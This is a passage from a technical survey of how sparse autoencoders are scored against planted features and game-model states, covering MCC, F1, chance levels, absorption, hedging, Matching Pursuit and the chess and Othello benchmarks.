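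One-to-one matching prevents double credit. Each latent may pair with at most one feature and each feature with at most one latent, and the score is the average cosine under the best possible pairing. Here the best pairing is A with 1, B with 2 and C with 3, which again gives 0.67. The result equals the feature-side score because each feature happens to have a different best latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this average the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) and define it as

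MCC = (1 / min(L, N)) Σ |wⱼ · dᵢ|, summed over the matched pairs.

The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying every one. A greedy method, which repeatedly picks the highest remaining cosine, can do much worse. Suppose one latent has cosines of 0.75 and 0.60 with two features, and a second latent has cosines of 0.70 and 0.05 with the same features. The greedy method picks 0.75, which leaves only 0.05 for the second latent, for a mean of 0.40. The best pairing uses 0.60 and 0.70, for a mean of 0.65.

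Because the divisor is min(L, N), the MCC of a narrow SAE leaves out features that have no partner. On SynthSAEBench, these are three quarters of the features, so an SAE could have an MCC of 1 and still miss them. Researchers also use the abbreviation for more than one quantity. O'Neill and colleagues compute their MCC from Pearson correlations, once for the directions and once for the firing strengths. For directions in many dimensions, this is nearly the same as the cosine, but for firing strengths it is a different test, so readers need to know what the researchers correlated to interpret a reported MCC.

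Uniqueness measures duplication directly, as the number of different features that are some latent's best match divided by the number of latents. Latents A and B share feature 1, so uniqueness is 2/3. The score does not depend on how good the matches are, so it is easy to misread on its own. Matching each of 4,096 random directions to the nearest of 16,384 features would give about 3,600 different features, for a uniqueness of about 0.88.

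### What cosine to expect by chance

The best of many cosines is well above zero even when the SAE has learned nothing. In D dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√D. The probability that it exceeds t is at most about e^(−Dt²/2). Among N random directions, the highest cosine is therefore near the value of t at which N · e^(−Dt²/2) equals 1, which is

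t ≈ √(2 ln N / D).

N is the number of candidates in the search, so it is the number of latents for a feature-side score and the number of features for a latent-side score. The formula gives about 0.15 for 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions and about 0.40 for 3,200 in 100. These values are slightly too high. The exact distribution, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state for absolute cosines, gives about 0.14 and 0.36. (The simpler √(ln N / D) mentioned earlier is too low because it lacks the factor of 2.)

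The chance level of an average cosine therefore depends on the experiment's design. With 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, a wholly random dictionary would have a feature-side mean of 0.36, and an SAE that found 9% of the features perfectly and was otherwise random would have a mean of about 0.42. In 768 dimensions, a mean of 0.42 would be far above chance.

A fixed threshold such as 0.8 avoids the floor in both designs. Even in 100 dimensions, the probability that any of the ten million latent-feature pairs reaches 0.8 by chance is below one in a million. But the threshold hides partial recovery. A cosine of 0.5 in 768 dimensions is nearly 14 standard deviations from zero, so the latent has certainly learned something about the feature, yet the threshold counts it as a complete failure. A latent can also pass while mixing features. If it points 0.8 along one feature and 0.6 along a second,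 perpendicular one, it counts as a recovery of the first, although 36% of its squared length belongs to the second. A histogram of the best cosines shows both cases, which a single percentage would hide.

When activations have very few dimensions, random latents can pass even a strict cosine threshold. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs with 128 latents on the 8-dimensional activations of a toy network and counted a feature as recovered if its best absolute cosine was at least 0.90. A random direction in 8 dimensions has about a 0.09% chance of reaching 0.90 with a given feature, so 128 random latents would "recover" about 11% of the features. At a threshold of 0.8, they would recover about 71%. One deliberately poor SAE in Bal's comparison recovered 11%, the same as expected from random directions. The simplest safeguard is to score a random dictionary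 of the same size on the same features and report the result next to the SAE's.

### Scoring a latent as a detector

The second kind of score treats each latent as a yes-or-no detector of its matched feature. Precision is the share of the latent's firings on which the feature is present. Recall is the share of the feature's occurrences on which the latent fires. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × correct firings / (firings + occurrences).

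Suppose the three features occur 1,000, 500 and 100 times in 10,000 activations. If each latent is paired with the feature nearest to it in direction, the latents might perform as follows.

| Latent | Feature | Firings | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 1 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| C | 3 | 300 | 90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.45 |

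The mean F1 is 0.63. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso calculate it by matching each latent to its nearest feature and averaging over latents, so, like the latent-side cosine, it doesn't penalize features that no latent is matched to. Under one-to-one matching, latent B would have to be matched to feature 2. If B and feature 2 are unrelated, they coincide on about 25 activations, B's F1 falls to 0.05, and the mean falls to 0.47.

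Accuracy is useless here because most features are absent most of the time. A latent that never fires is 99.95% accurate for a feature that occurs on 0.05% of activations, but its F1 is zero. Its precision is 0/0, which should count as zero in the mean, because leaving dead latents out would raise the score of an SAE with wasted capacity. The supervised probes on SynthSAEBench have an average F1 of 0.974 but an accuracy of 0.9998, which leaves almost no room to distinguish good detectors from better ones.

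F1 also has a chance level, which depends on how common the feature is. A latent that fires on every activation has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the feature's firing rate p, so its F1 is 2p / (1 + p). In SynthSAEBench, that is 0.57 for the most common feature (p = 0.4) and 0.001 for the rarest.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shows how to correct for the effect of rare firing when comparing SAEs trained on a real language model. It measures the Jaccard overlap between two latents, which is the number of activations on which both fire divided by the number on which at least one does. This equals F1 / (2 − F1). For one SAE, 85% of the latents had an overlap below 0.1 with every latent of the reference SAEs. When Mendoza-Smith replaced each latent's firings with equally many random ones, 97% fell below 0.1. Rarity alone therefore makes low overlaps common, so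 the 85% figure doesn't by itself show that the SAEs learned different things. The same control works with planted features.

### Choosing a firing threshold

Researchers have to decide how strong an output must be to count as a firing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso count anything above zero. This scores the SAE as it is, but a very weak mistaken firing then lowers precision as much as a strong one.

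Latent C shows how much the choice of threshold can matter. Of its 300 firings, 210 are false. Suppose that nearly all the false ones are weak, and that a threshold of 1 removes 200 of them along with 5 of the 90 correct ones. Precision rises from 0.30 to 0.89, recall falls from 0.90 to 0.85, and F1 rises from 0.45 to 0.87. In this case, the latent already contained the information about its feature, but weak interference from other features lowered its precision.

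For the supervised probes on SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds per feature on 200,000 validation activations and kept the one with the highest F1. They didn't tune thresholds for the SAEs, which may explain part of the gap between the probes and the SAEs. A fair comparison reports the SAE's F1 with the threshold at zero, which measures what each latent detects, and again with a threshold tuned for each latent, which measures what it could detect given labels that nobody has for a real model. The tuning has to use separate data, because the best of 499 thresholds will look better than it is on the data used to select it, especially for rare features.

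F1 at any threshold depends on whether a latent fires above that threshold, but not on how strongly. The Pearson correlation between a latent's strengths and its feature's strengths also depends on how strongly they fire. Multiplying all the SAE's strengths by a constant doesn't change the correlation, which is appropriate because their scale is arbitrary.

### Why directions and firings can disagree

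In most SAEs, the decoder that holds the directions and the encoder that produces the firings have separate weights. Chanin includes a control SAE whose decoder directions are shuffled among the latents. The set of directions is unchanged, so every direction score stays the same, but each latent now fires for one feature and has the direction of another. F1 collapses if the experimenter pairs latents with features by direction, but doesn't change if the experimenter pairs them by their firings. The scores therefore reveal the mismatch only when both use the same pairing.

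Bal found a subtler case in a good SAE. The toy network received 32 synthetic features and represented 22 of them in its 8 dimensions, some as pairs pointing in opposite directions. For two of these pairs, the SAE learned only one latent per pair. Because the score used absolute cosines, that latent counted as a nearly perfect match for both features, with absolute cosines above 0.999. But its output cannot be negative, so it fired for only one of them. Two of the 22 features counted as recovered therefore had matched latents that never fired on 500 inputs containing the feature. Keeping the sign of the cosine removes this error for any SAE whose latents cannot go negative.

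Bal's abstract also gives a figure of up to 77% for a degraded SAE, supposedly among features that passed the 0.90 threshold. In the body of the paper, that figure is 17 of all 22 matched pairs, most of which were below the threshold. In a later run, 3 of the 18 features that did pass had latents that never fired. Bal proposes presenting each feature alone and recording the fraction of inputs on which its matched latent fires. This check takes little compute and measures recall under the easiest conditions.

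Conversely, a latent can fire on exactly the right tokens but have a low cosine with the planted direction when the architecture restricts the decoder. Mendoza-Smith's SAEs allow each decoder direction only a few non-zero coordinates. If 7 of 512 coordinates are non-zero, the cosine with a direction spread evenly over all 512 cannot exceed √(7/512), or about 0.12. Mendoza-Smith therefore compares firings.

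Training choices can also affect MCC and F1 differently. In Chanin's tests on SynthSAEBench, MCC stayed high when L0 was large, while F1 declined past a clear optimum for most architectures. Raising L0 adds firings, which increases recall and lowers precision, but the extra firings need not change the directions much. Setting L0 too low does damage the directions. In a toy test in *Sparse but Wrong*, an SAE with the true L0 of 11 learned 50 correlated features exactly, and one with an L0 of 5 did not. The data can also affect the two scores differently. On SynthSAEBench, a greater spread of firing strengths made every SAE worse at detecting firings but improved MCC. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that the spread makes the directions easier to learn.

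One can locate such a disagreement by matching the encoder and the decoder to the truth separately. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this between SAEs. It runs the Hungarian algorithm once on the encoder weights and once on the decoder directions, then counts how often both runs give a latent the same partner. With planted features, the partners would be the true directions. This count is more informative than the encoder's cosines, because a good encoder should not point exactly along its feature when features overlap. The best linear detector tilts away from the neighbours that would otherwise trigger it.

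### Weighting rare features

A plain average over features gives one that fires on 6% of activations the same weight as one that fires on 0.0003%. Weighting each feature by its firing rate pᵢ gives a different score,

Σ pᵢ rᵢ / Σ pᵢ,

where rᵢ is the feature's cosine or F1, or 1 or 0 for recovered or not. The two can differ enormously. In the heavy-tailed data of Korznikov and colleagues, the most common 9% of features account for about 59% of all firings, and the most common 43% account for nearly 99%. An SAE that found only those 43% would look mediocre by the first score and almost perfect by the second.

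The equal-weight score better measures whether a method finds the dictionary, while the weighted score measures how much of a typical activation the correct latents cover. Korznikov and colleagues plot recovery against firing rate, which avoids choosing between the two scores. Such a plot, or a table with one row for each tenfold range of rates, also shows whether failures are confined to features that rarely fire.

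To see the rarest features in that design fire even 100 times, the experimenter would need about 32 million activations. With independent features, the experimenter can instead force a feature to fire in a special test set and measure recall there. Precision then needs a correction, because the test set contains far too many positives. If R is the recall and q the rate of false firings when the feature is absent,

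precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)q).

For a feature with p = 0.0005, a latent with a recall of 0.9 and a false-firing rate of 0.001 has a precision of only 0.31. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, its precision would be 0.999.

### Explained variance

Most validations also report explained variance,

1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²,

where E is the average over activations. It is worth reporting because a very low value reveals failed training, and because it is available for real models too, so it connects the synthetic results to the rest of the literature. The denominator has to measure variation around the mean. If it used the raw squared length of the activations, then with a constant offset of γ = 8, an SAE that output only the constant would appear to explain 98%.

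Explained variance does not measure recovery, partly because it weights features by how much they contribute to the activations. In the heavy-tailed data, the most common 9% of features contribute nearly 60% of the variance, which helps explain how SAEs with so few correct features could reach 0.71. The remaining latents need to account for only a little more variance, and they can do that without matching any feature.

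Explained variance can rise even as recovery of the planted features gets worse. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features in SynthSAEBench overlap more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, but their MCC and F1 fell. This is probably because overlapping directions give the SAEs' step-by-step selection more ways to fit the residual.

A narrow SAE can also raise its explained variance by mixing features. To check for this, the experimenter can reconstruct the activations using the true directions and strengths of as many features as the SAE has latents, then compute the explained variance. If the SAE explains more variance than this reconstruction, some of its own reconstruction must come from something other than those features.

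## What tests on planted features have found

The earliest results were encouraging. In 2022, the Conjecture team trained ordinary L1 autoencoders on activations made from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five features active at a time. The decoder directions came close to the planted ones. This slightly surprised the team, who had thought it plausible that the autoencoders would reconstruct the activations well without finding the underlying features. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models* repeated the result and mentions two further replications, by Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and by Adam Shai.

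The autoencoders recovered the planted features best with penalty weights between roughly 0.03 and 0.3. A penalty that was too weak gave low reconstruction error but poor recovery. Dictionary width mattered less than the penalty. Dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features recovered almost all the features, although wider dictionaries needed heavier penalties.

This task was easy by later standards. The compressed sensing guide k ln(N/k) puts the number of dimensions needed at about 23, and the data had 256. The features were also only weakly correlated. Later studies used more crowded directions, rarer features, stronger correlations and hierarchies, and the SAEs did much worse.

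### Equal and unequal firing rates

When all 3,200 features in Korznikov and colleagues' data fired equally often, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them at a cosine threshold of 0.8. The BatchTopK SAE recovered only 3, and the JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs also recovered almost none. These last three SAEs still explained about 67% of the variance, which many researchers would consider a reasonable reconstruction.

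TopK and BatchTopK differ only in whether they select the strongest latents for each activation or across a batch, so the large gap between them is surprising. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that fixing the number of latents per activation leaves less room for alternative solutions, but they did not test this explanation. BatchTopK can find planted features in easier data, such as the data in *Sparse but Wrong*, which contains 50 correlated but perpendicular features.

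With heavy-tailed firing rates, TopK's recovery rate fell to 43%, and the other three SAEs recovered 7 to 9% of the features. Nearly all the recovered features were common ones. If each SAE had recovered exactly the most common features, the rarest would fire on about 1 activation in 1,100 for TopK and about 1 in 30 or 40 for the others. The Matryoshka SAE found slightly more mid-frequency features than the other two non-TopK SAEs, but missed some of the most common.

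The rare features are missing partly because common ones dominate the reconstruction error. A latent that slightly improves the reconstruction of common features can therefore reduce the error more than one that represents a rare feature perfectly. But this can't be the whole explanation, because TopK found about five times as many features as the others on the same data.

### Results on SynthSAEBench

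Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained L1, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit SAEs on SynthSAEBench, with L0 values from 15 to 45 and five random seeds for each. The Matryoshka SAEs had the highest MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. The Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU came between the two and performed almost identically at L0 values of 20 and 25.

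Even the best SAE scored well below the supervised probes, whose F1 averaged 0.974. Changing L0 could not close the gap, because a higher L0 raised recall but lowered precision.

The order of the variants was mostly stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the data. Matryoshka SAEs still had the best latents with a deeper hierarchy, which had six levels below each root and two children per feature. One exception was L1 SAEs, which did poorly elsewhere but had the best MCC when firing strengths varied widely. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say they don't know why. Stronger random correlations raised the explained variance of most variants and slightly lowered F1. The number of shared random factors behind the correlations made practically no difference.

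### Why the two studies rank the variants differently

The two studies disagree about whether Matryoshka SAEs recover more of the planted features than BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs. TopK does best in Korznikov and colleagues' study, which did not test L1 or Matching Pursuit. This doesn't directly contradict Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that Matryoshka does best, because they did not test plain TopK.

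Differences in the data and in SAE width could explain why the results on SynthSAEBench differ from those of Korznikov and colleagues. SynthSAEBench has a hierarchy, which Matryoshka SAEs are meant to handle, and the data of Korznikov and colleagues has none. Their data is also more crowded and, in the heavy-tailed version, has many rarer features. The SAEs on SynthSAEBench were narrower, so they could do well by finding only common features.

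However, Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four variants on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka again came last. The table shows the share of features each variant recovered on their own data and its mean best cosine on SynthSAEBench.

| Variant | Own data, equal rates | Own data, heavy-tailed | SynthSAEBench, L0 = 20 | SynthSAEBench, L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% | 0.64 | 0.83 |
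| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 7–9% | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% | 0.31 | 0.38 |

The data therefore can't explain the whole disagreement. The width of the SAEs might, but Korznikov and colleagues don't report it for this experiment. If they averaged over features, as in their own setup, the SAEs must have been wider than the recommended 4,096 latents. At that width there are four features per latent, so the best an SAE could do is point each latent equally at four features. This gives a cosine of 0.5 with each, or slightly more because the features overlap, which is well below the 0.83 that TopK scored. If they averaged over latents instead, the SAEs may have been narrow, and something other than width must explain the disagreement.

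Training details are another possible cause. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that many latents in their Matryoshka SAEs almost never fired when L0 was low. They reduced the number of these latents by adding a loss term that trains the inactive latents in each nested dictionary on that dictionary's own reconstruction error. A Matryoshka SAE without this term would do worse at an L0 of 20. The L0 values also differ, with 20 below the true average of 34 and 100 above it.

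Korznikov and colleagues say their results on SynthSAEBench confirm that high explained variance can accompany poor recovery. This is true of individual SAEs. One BatchTopK SAE, for example, had an explained variance of 0.89 but a mean cosine of 0.49. Across variants, however, the one with the best reconstruction also had the best recovery at both L0 values, and the one with the worst reconstruction had the worst recovery. The Matching Pursuit results are stronger evidence that a variant with better reconstruction can have worse recovery.

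Neither study is a good basis for choosing an SAE variant for a language model. Korznikov and colleagues consider TopK's lead an artifact of their simplified data, because on real activations a trained TopK SAE barely outperformed versions with partly random weights. The tests are more useful for showing why SAEs fail, and smaller experiments have isolated several causes.

### Absorption

Absorption affects features that form a hierarchy. Suppose the feature "animal" fires on 50% of inputs and the feature "dog" on 20%, always together with "animal". Both have strength 1, and their directions, a and d, are perpendicular. An SAE with two latents has two ways to reconstruct every input exactly.

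| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, true dictionary | Active latents, absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal other than a dog | 30% | "animal" | "animal" |
| Dog | 20% | "animal" and "dog" | "dog", with direction a + d |
| No animal | 50% | none | none |
| L0 | | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The absorbed dictionary is sparser, with no loss of accuracy. But its "animal" latent fires on only 30 of every 50 animals, so its recall is 60%. It never fires on anything else, so its F1 is 0.75. Someone who looked only at the inputs that activate it would see only animals and might not notice that dogs were missing.

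The absorbed dictionary also has a lower L1 penalty. With directions of length one, the "dog" latent must fire with strength √2 to produce a + d. The average penalty is 0.3 + 0.2 × 1.41 = 0.58, compared with 0.7 for the true dictionary.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that training can move towards this solution in small steps. They consider a family of SAEs in which the encoder weights of the "animal" latent are a − δd and the decoder direction of the "dog" latent is d + δa, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). On a dog, the "animal" latent fires with strength 1 − δ, and the "dog" latent supplies the missing δa, so the reconstruction is exact for every δ. With the percentages above, the sum of the firing strengths is on average

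0.3 + 0.2 × (2 − δ),

which falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.5 as δ rises. L0 drops only when δ reaches 1, but the L1 penalty pushes towards absorption all the way. (The decoder directions in this proof are not fixed at length one. Fixing them makes the decrease smaller but does not reverse it.)

The proof covers only this family of solutions, so it doesn't show that training will reach one of them. Chanin and colleagues therefore trained SAEs with four latents on four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. When one feature (the child) could fire only together with another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still learned the two unrelated features perfectly. Overlapping features or too few latents cannot explain this failure, because the features were perpendicular and the SAE had enough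 latents for each to have its own.

Absorption can also be partial. When the parent's strength varied, the child's latent could not always supply the right amount of the parent direction, so the parent's latent fired weakly to make up the difference. The parent's latent fired at 1.00 when the parent was alone, at 0.22 when both features were present at strength 1, and not at all when the parent's strength fell to 0.75 with the child present. Absorption also doesn't require a strict hierarchy. In another test, 5% of the child's firings occurred without the parent, and the parent's latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present.

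Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty. The data had twelve features, with an average of about 2.14 active at once (the true L0), but the SAE was limited to an average of 2 active latents. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, so the absorbed dictionary fitted within the limit and the true one did not. The experiment shows that absorption doesn't require an L1 penalty, but not that it would occur in a BatchTopK SAE with an L0 limit high enough for the true features.

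Direction scores and firing scores give opposite results here. The "animal" latent has a cosine of 1 with the "animal" direction but misses 40% of the feature's occurrences. The "dog" latent fires on exactly the right inputs but has a cosine of only 0.71 with the "dog" direction, below the usual threshold of 0.8. A validation on hierarchical data therefore needs both scores.

The same example suggests why Matryoshka SAEs do well on SynthSAEBench. Suppose the smallest nested dictionary contains only the "animal" latent and must reconstruct the activations alone. Leaving the bias aside, its average squared error is 0.4 if the latent skips dogs, because it then misses two features on 20% of inputs. The error is only 0.2 if the latent fires on every animal, so training pushes it to fire on dogs too. But the error falls further, to 0.12, if the latent's output is a + 0.4d, since 40% of animals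 in the data are dogs. The nested loss thus reduces absorption but encourages the parent's latent to include some of the child feature.

### Composed features

SAEs can also merge features that have no hierarchy. In the earlier example with colours and shapes, the latents stood for pairs such as "red circle". *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* reports that some SAEs found the true directions at high learning rates and low penalty weights. Other runs with the same settings learned the pairs and had a lower loss, so choosing the run with the lowest loss would have meant choosing the wrong dictionary.

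The post also tested Demian Till's proposed remedy, an extra penalty on the cosine similarity between latents, but it didn't help. Rotating all four arrows together leaves the angles between them unchanged, so this penalty is the same for the pairs as for the true features. When the penalty used absolute values, some SAEs ended up with two latents pointing in the same direction.

The L1 penalty can favour the true dictionary over pairs if enough inputs contain only one feature. Suppose some inputs contain only a colour or only a shape, and strengths are uniform between 0 and 1. The true dictionary uses one latent for such an input, with an average penalty of 0.5, while the rotated dictionary uses two, with an average of 0.71. For inputs with both a colour and a shape, the averages are 1 and 0.94. The true dictionary therefore has the lower overall penalty when more than about 22% of inputs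 contain a single feature.

At the 75% used in the post's experiment, the average L1 penalty would be about 0.63 for the true dictionary and 0.77 for the rotated one. The penalty therefore explains why SAEs learn pairs when colours and shapes always appear together, but not why they often still missed the true features in that experiment. Those misses seem to come from the training process.

### Hedging and a badly set L0

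When an SAE has too few latents, it can reduce its error by mixing correlated features, which researchers call hedging. *Feature Hedging* (2025) describes an experiment in which a second feature fires on 20% of the inputs that contain a first feature and on 10% of the others. If the SAE has only one latent, which fires exactly when the first feature is present, the bias can supply 0.1 of the second feature, its average when the first is absent. When the latent fires, that average rises to 0.2, so the best decoder direction is the first feature plus 0.1 of the second.

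This small addition lowers the squared error due to the second feature on those inputs from 0.17 to 0.16. If the features were independent, the expected amount of the second feature would be the same with or without the first, and the best addition would be zero. If they tended to exclude each other, the best addition would be negative.

In the experiment, hedging occurred with an L1 penalty weight of 0.001 but not with a weight of 0.1. According to the paper, the mixed latent fires slightly more often than a correct one, so a heavy enough penalty can outweigh the improvement in reconstruction if the correlation is weak. An SAE with a latent for each feature learned both features correctly despite the correlation. Hedging therefore differs from absorption, which occurred even though the SAE had enough latents for every feature.

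Setting L0 too low has a similar effect even when the SAE is wide enough. *Sparse but Wrong* shows this with five perpendicular features, each firing on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. A second SAE, with an L0 of 1.8, started from the correct solution, but training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a positive component of the first feature. When the correlations were negative, the components were negative too.

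The negative components matter because most topics in language exclude one another. The paper gives the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter" merely because the two rarely occur together.

In the larger test, with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions and the same L0. At L0 values of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their latents barely resembled the features. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct at an L0 of 18, while every latent was affected at an L0 of 5.

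The true L0 of a real model is unknown, so the paper proposes a way to estimate it. If latents are unmixed, most of them should be nearly perpendicular to any given activation. The researcher multiplies a batch of activations by all decoder directions, sorts the results from highest to lowest, and takes the value at a fixed rank well beyond the expected number of active latents. A high value suggests mixing. In the toy data, this value was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs depended less on this estimate, because a wide range of penalty weights gave an L0 near 11.

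When applied to the small language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the method pointed to an L0 of around 200. Single latents and small groups of latents were also best at detecting labelled properties around that L0. Many published SAEs have an L0 below 100. The estimate of 200 is approximate, partly because different latents may have different ideal thresholds. At an L0 of 750, some latents appeared less mixed than at 200, while others appeared more mixed.

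### The limits of a one-step encoder

An SAE's encoder computes all firing strengths in one step, whereas an ideal algorithm could search for the best combination of features for each activation. The resulting loss of accuracy is called the amortisation gap. O'Neill and colleagues proved that the gap exists whenever there are more features than dimensions, but its size depends heavily on the data.

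A rough calculation suggests that features are easier to detect in SynthSAEBench than in the equal-rate data of Korznikov and colleagues. If each latent's encoder weights point along its feature, the other active features add an error to the latent's input, typically about the activation's length divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. In SynthSAEBench, this error is about 28/√768, or about 1, while a present feature contributes 4 to 5, so a threshold can easily separate the two. In the equal-rate data, the typical error is about 0.5 and a present feature contributes only about 1.

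With 3,200 latents, errors of that size cause many false firings. If the encoder kept the 20 latents with the highest inputs, only about 7 of them would belong to features that were present. Other encoder weights could do little better, because the directions in this data are spread evenly. So the TopK SAE that found 99.9% of the directions was probably wrong about most firings. Korznikov and colleagues did not measure this, because they scored only directions.

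On SynthSAEBench, supervised probes with the same form as the SAE's encoder reach an F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reaches 0.88. The encoder's form therefore explains little of the SAE's shortfall. Most of its errors must come from what it learned or from its untuned thresholds, and a better SAE could avoid them without a more powerful encoder.

### How Matching Pursuit fits overlaps

Matching Pursuit SAEs have a more powerful encoder. It picks each latent to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, so it can in principle account for overlaps that a one-step encoder ignores. When tested, these SAEs had better reconstruction but worse latents.

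This can happen even if the SAE starts with the correct directions. The three directions in the earlier worked sample were (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). If features 1 and 3 are each active with strength 2, the activation is (2, 2). Its projections on the three directions are 2, 2.8 and 2, so Matching Pursuit selects feature 2, which is absent. Feature 2 alone accounts for 98% of the activation's squared length, while either correct latent would account for only 50%. The next step adds feature 1 with a strength of 0.32 instead of 2. The two latents now account for more than 99% of the squared length, but feature 2 is false and feature 1 is far too weak.

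Such coincidences become more frequent as directions overlap more. This fits the earlier finding that Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance as overlap increased, even though their MCC and F1 fell. Every other variant explained less of the variance as overlap increased. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the Matching Pursuit SAEs were fitting the noise from superposition, and suggest this may be why researchers have struggled to improve on simple encoders.

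The evidence for the first conclusion is good, because the data contained no other structure that could explain why explained variance rose while recovery fell. The experiment doesn't establish the suggestion about encoders in general. Matching Pursuit is greedy and never reconsiders a choice, which causes the error in the example. An algorithm that compared whole combinations would find that features 1 and 3 reconstruct (2, 2) perfectly.

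### When the wrong dictionary has the lower loss

These experiments show two kinds of failure that need different remedies. In the absorption example and in the SAE with an L0 of 5, the training loss is lower for a false dictionary than for the true one. More data or a better optimiser would not help, because even perfect training would produce a false dictionary. The researcher has to change the loss, the width or the L0. In other cases, the true dictionary has the lower loss, but training fails to reach it. This seems to have happened with the colours and shapes when 75% were single features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that it also explains the nearly inactive latents in their Matryoshka SAEs.

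When an SAE fails to recover planted features, experimenters can test whether the objective or the training is the cause. They can fix the decoder at the true directions, train only the encoder, and compare the resulting loss with that of an ordinary SAE of the same width and L0. If the ordinary SAE has the lower loss, the objective is the cause. If its loss is higher, training has stopped at a worse solution than one known to exist. For an SAE narrower than the true dictionary, the experimenter has to choose which features to include, and the most common ones are a natural choice. A useful second test is to start an SAE at the true solution and let all its weights train, as *Sparse but Wrong* did with an L0 of 1.8. This shows whether the true solution is stable.

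This comparison would be especially informative for the BatchTopK SAE that found 3 of 3,200 features. TopK's success shows that an SAE can learn the directions from that data, but it does not show whether those directions would give BatchTopK a lower loss than the dictionary it found.

The first kind of failure also undermines a common way of comparing methods on real models, in which researchers plot explained variance against L0 and prefer the SAE that explains more at the same L0. In the 50-feature test, the true dictionary explained less variance at every L0 below 11. Researchers using this comparison could therefore reject a training method that found a language model's true features in favour of one that mixed them.

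## Models of games and formal languages whose states are known

With planted features, the ground truth is fully known, but no neural network produced the vectors. Models trained on board games, formal languages or mazes are a compromise, because their activations come from a trained network and the rules determine the true state at every step. The rules don't specify which directions encode this state, so a test can usually check when an SAE's latents fire but not whether their directions are correct.

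### The chess and Othello models

The largest study of this kind is *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024). It uses two small language models, each with 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations. One was trained on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves, and the other on 16 million human chess games. In Othello, players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

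Both models received only lists of moves, such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3". Predicting legal moves still requires information about the board, such as the current colour of an Othello disc, which may have changed several times since a player placed it.

For each game, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs, each with 4,096 or 8,192 latents, on the activations after the sixth layer. These were L1 SAEs, Gated SAEs, and versions of both trained with a new method, p-annealing. P-annealing replaces the sum of the firing strengths in the penalty with the sum of their p-th powers and lowers p from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to counting active latents.

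They then listed board-state properties, which are yes-or-no questions about the position, such as whether a chess board has a white knight on f3. With 64 squares and 12 kinds of piece, chess has 768 such properties, and Othello has 128. A second list for chess covers tactics and strategy, including checks, pins, forks and castling rights.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Coverage measures how well single latents detect single properties. For each property g in the catalogue G, the researcher finds the latent with the highest F1 score and averages these scores:

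coverage = (1/|G|) Σ maxᵢ F1(latent i, g), summed over the properties g.

A latent counts as firing when its strength exceeds a fraction t of its maximum. The researcher tries values of t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and keeps the best coverage. The formula in the paper allows a different t for each property, but the text describes one t for the whole SAE. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) also applies the metric with a single t.

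Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together determine the board. The researcher uses 1,000 games to list, for each latent, every property it detects with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, the predicted board at each position contains every piece listed for at least one of the latents that fire there. The reconstruction score is the F1 score of the predicted board against the true board, ignoring empty squares and averaged over positions.

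Suppose a chess SAE has three latents that fire as follows in 1,000 positions.

| Position | Number of positions | Latent that fires |
|---|---|---|
| Knight on f3 and pawn on e4 | 200 | A |
| Knight on f3 only | 200 | B |
| Pawn on e4 only | 300 | C |
| Neither | 300 | none |

The best detectors of the knight are A and B, each with an F1 of 2 × 200 / (200 + 400) = 0.67. The best detector of the pawn is C, with an F1 of 2 × 300 / (300 + 500) = 0.75. Coverage is the average of these two scores, 0.71. But all three latents have perfect precision, and their combined votes place both pieces correctly in every position, so reconstruction is perfect.

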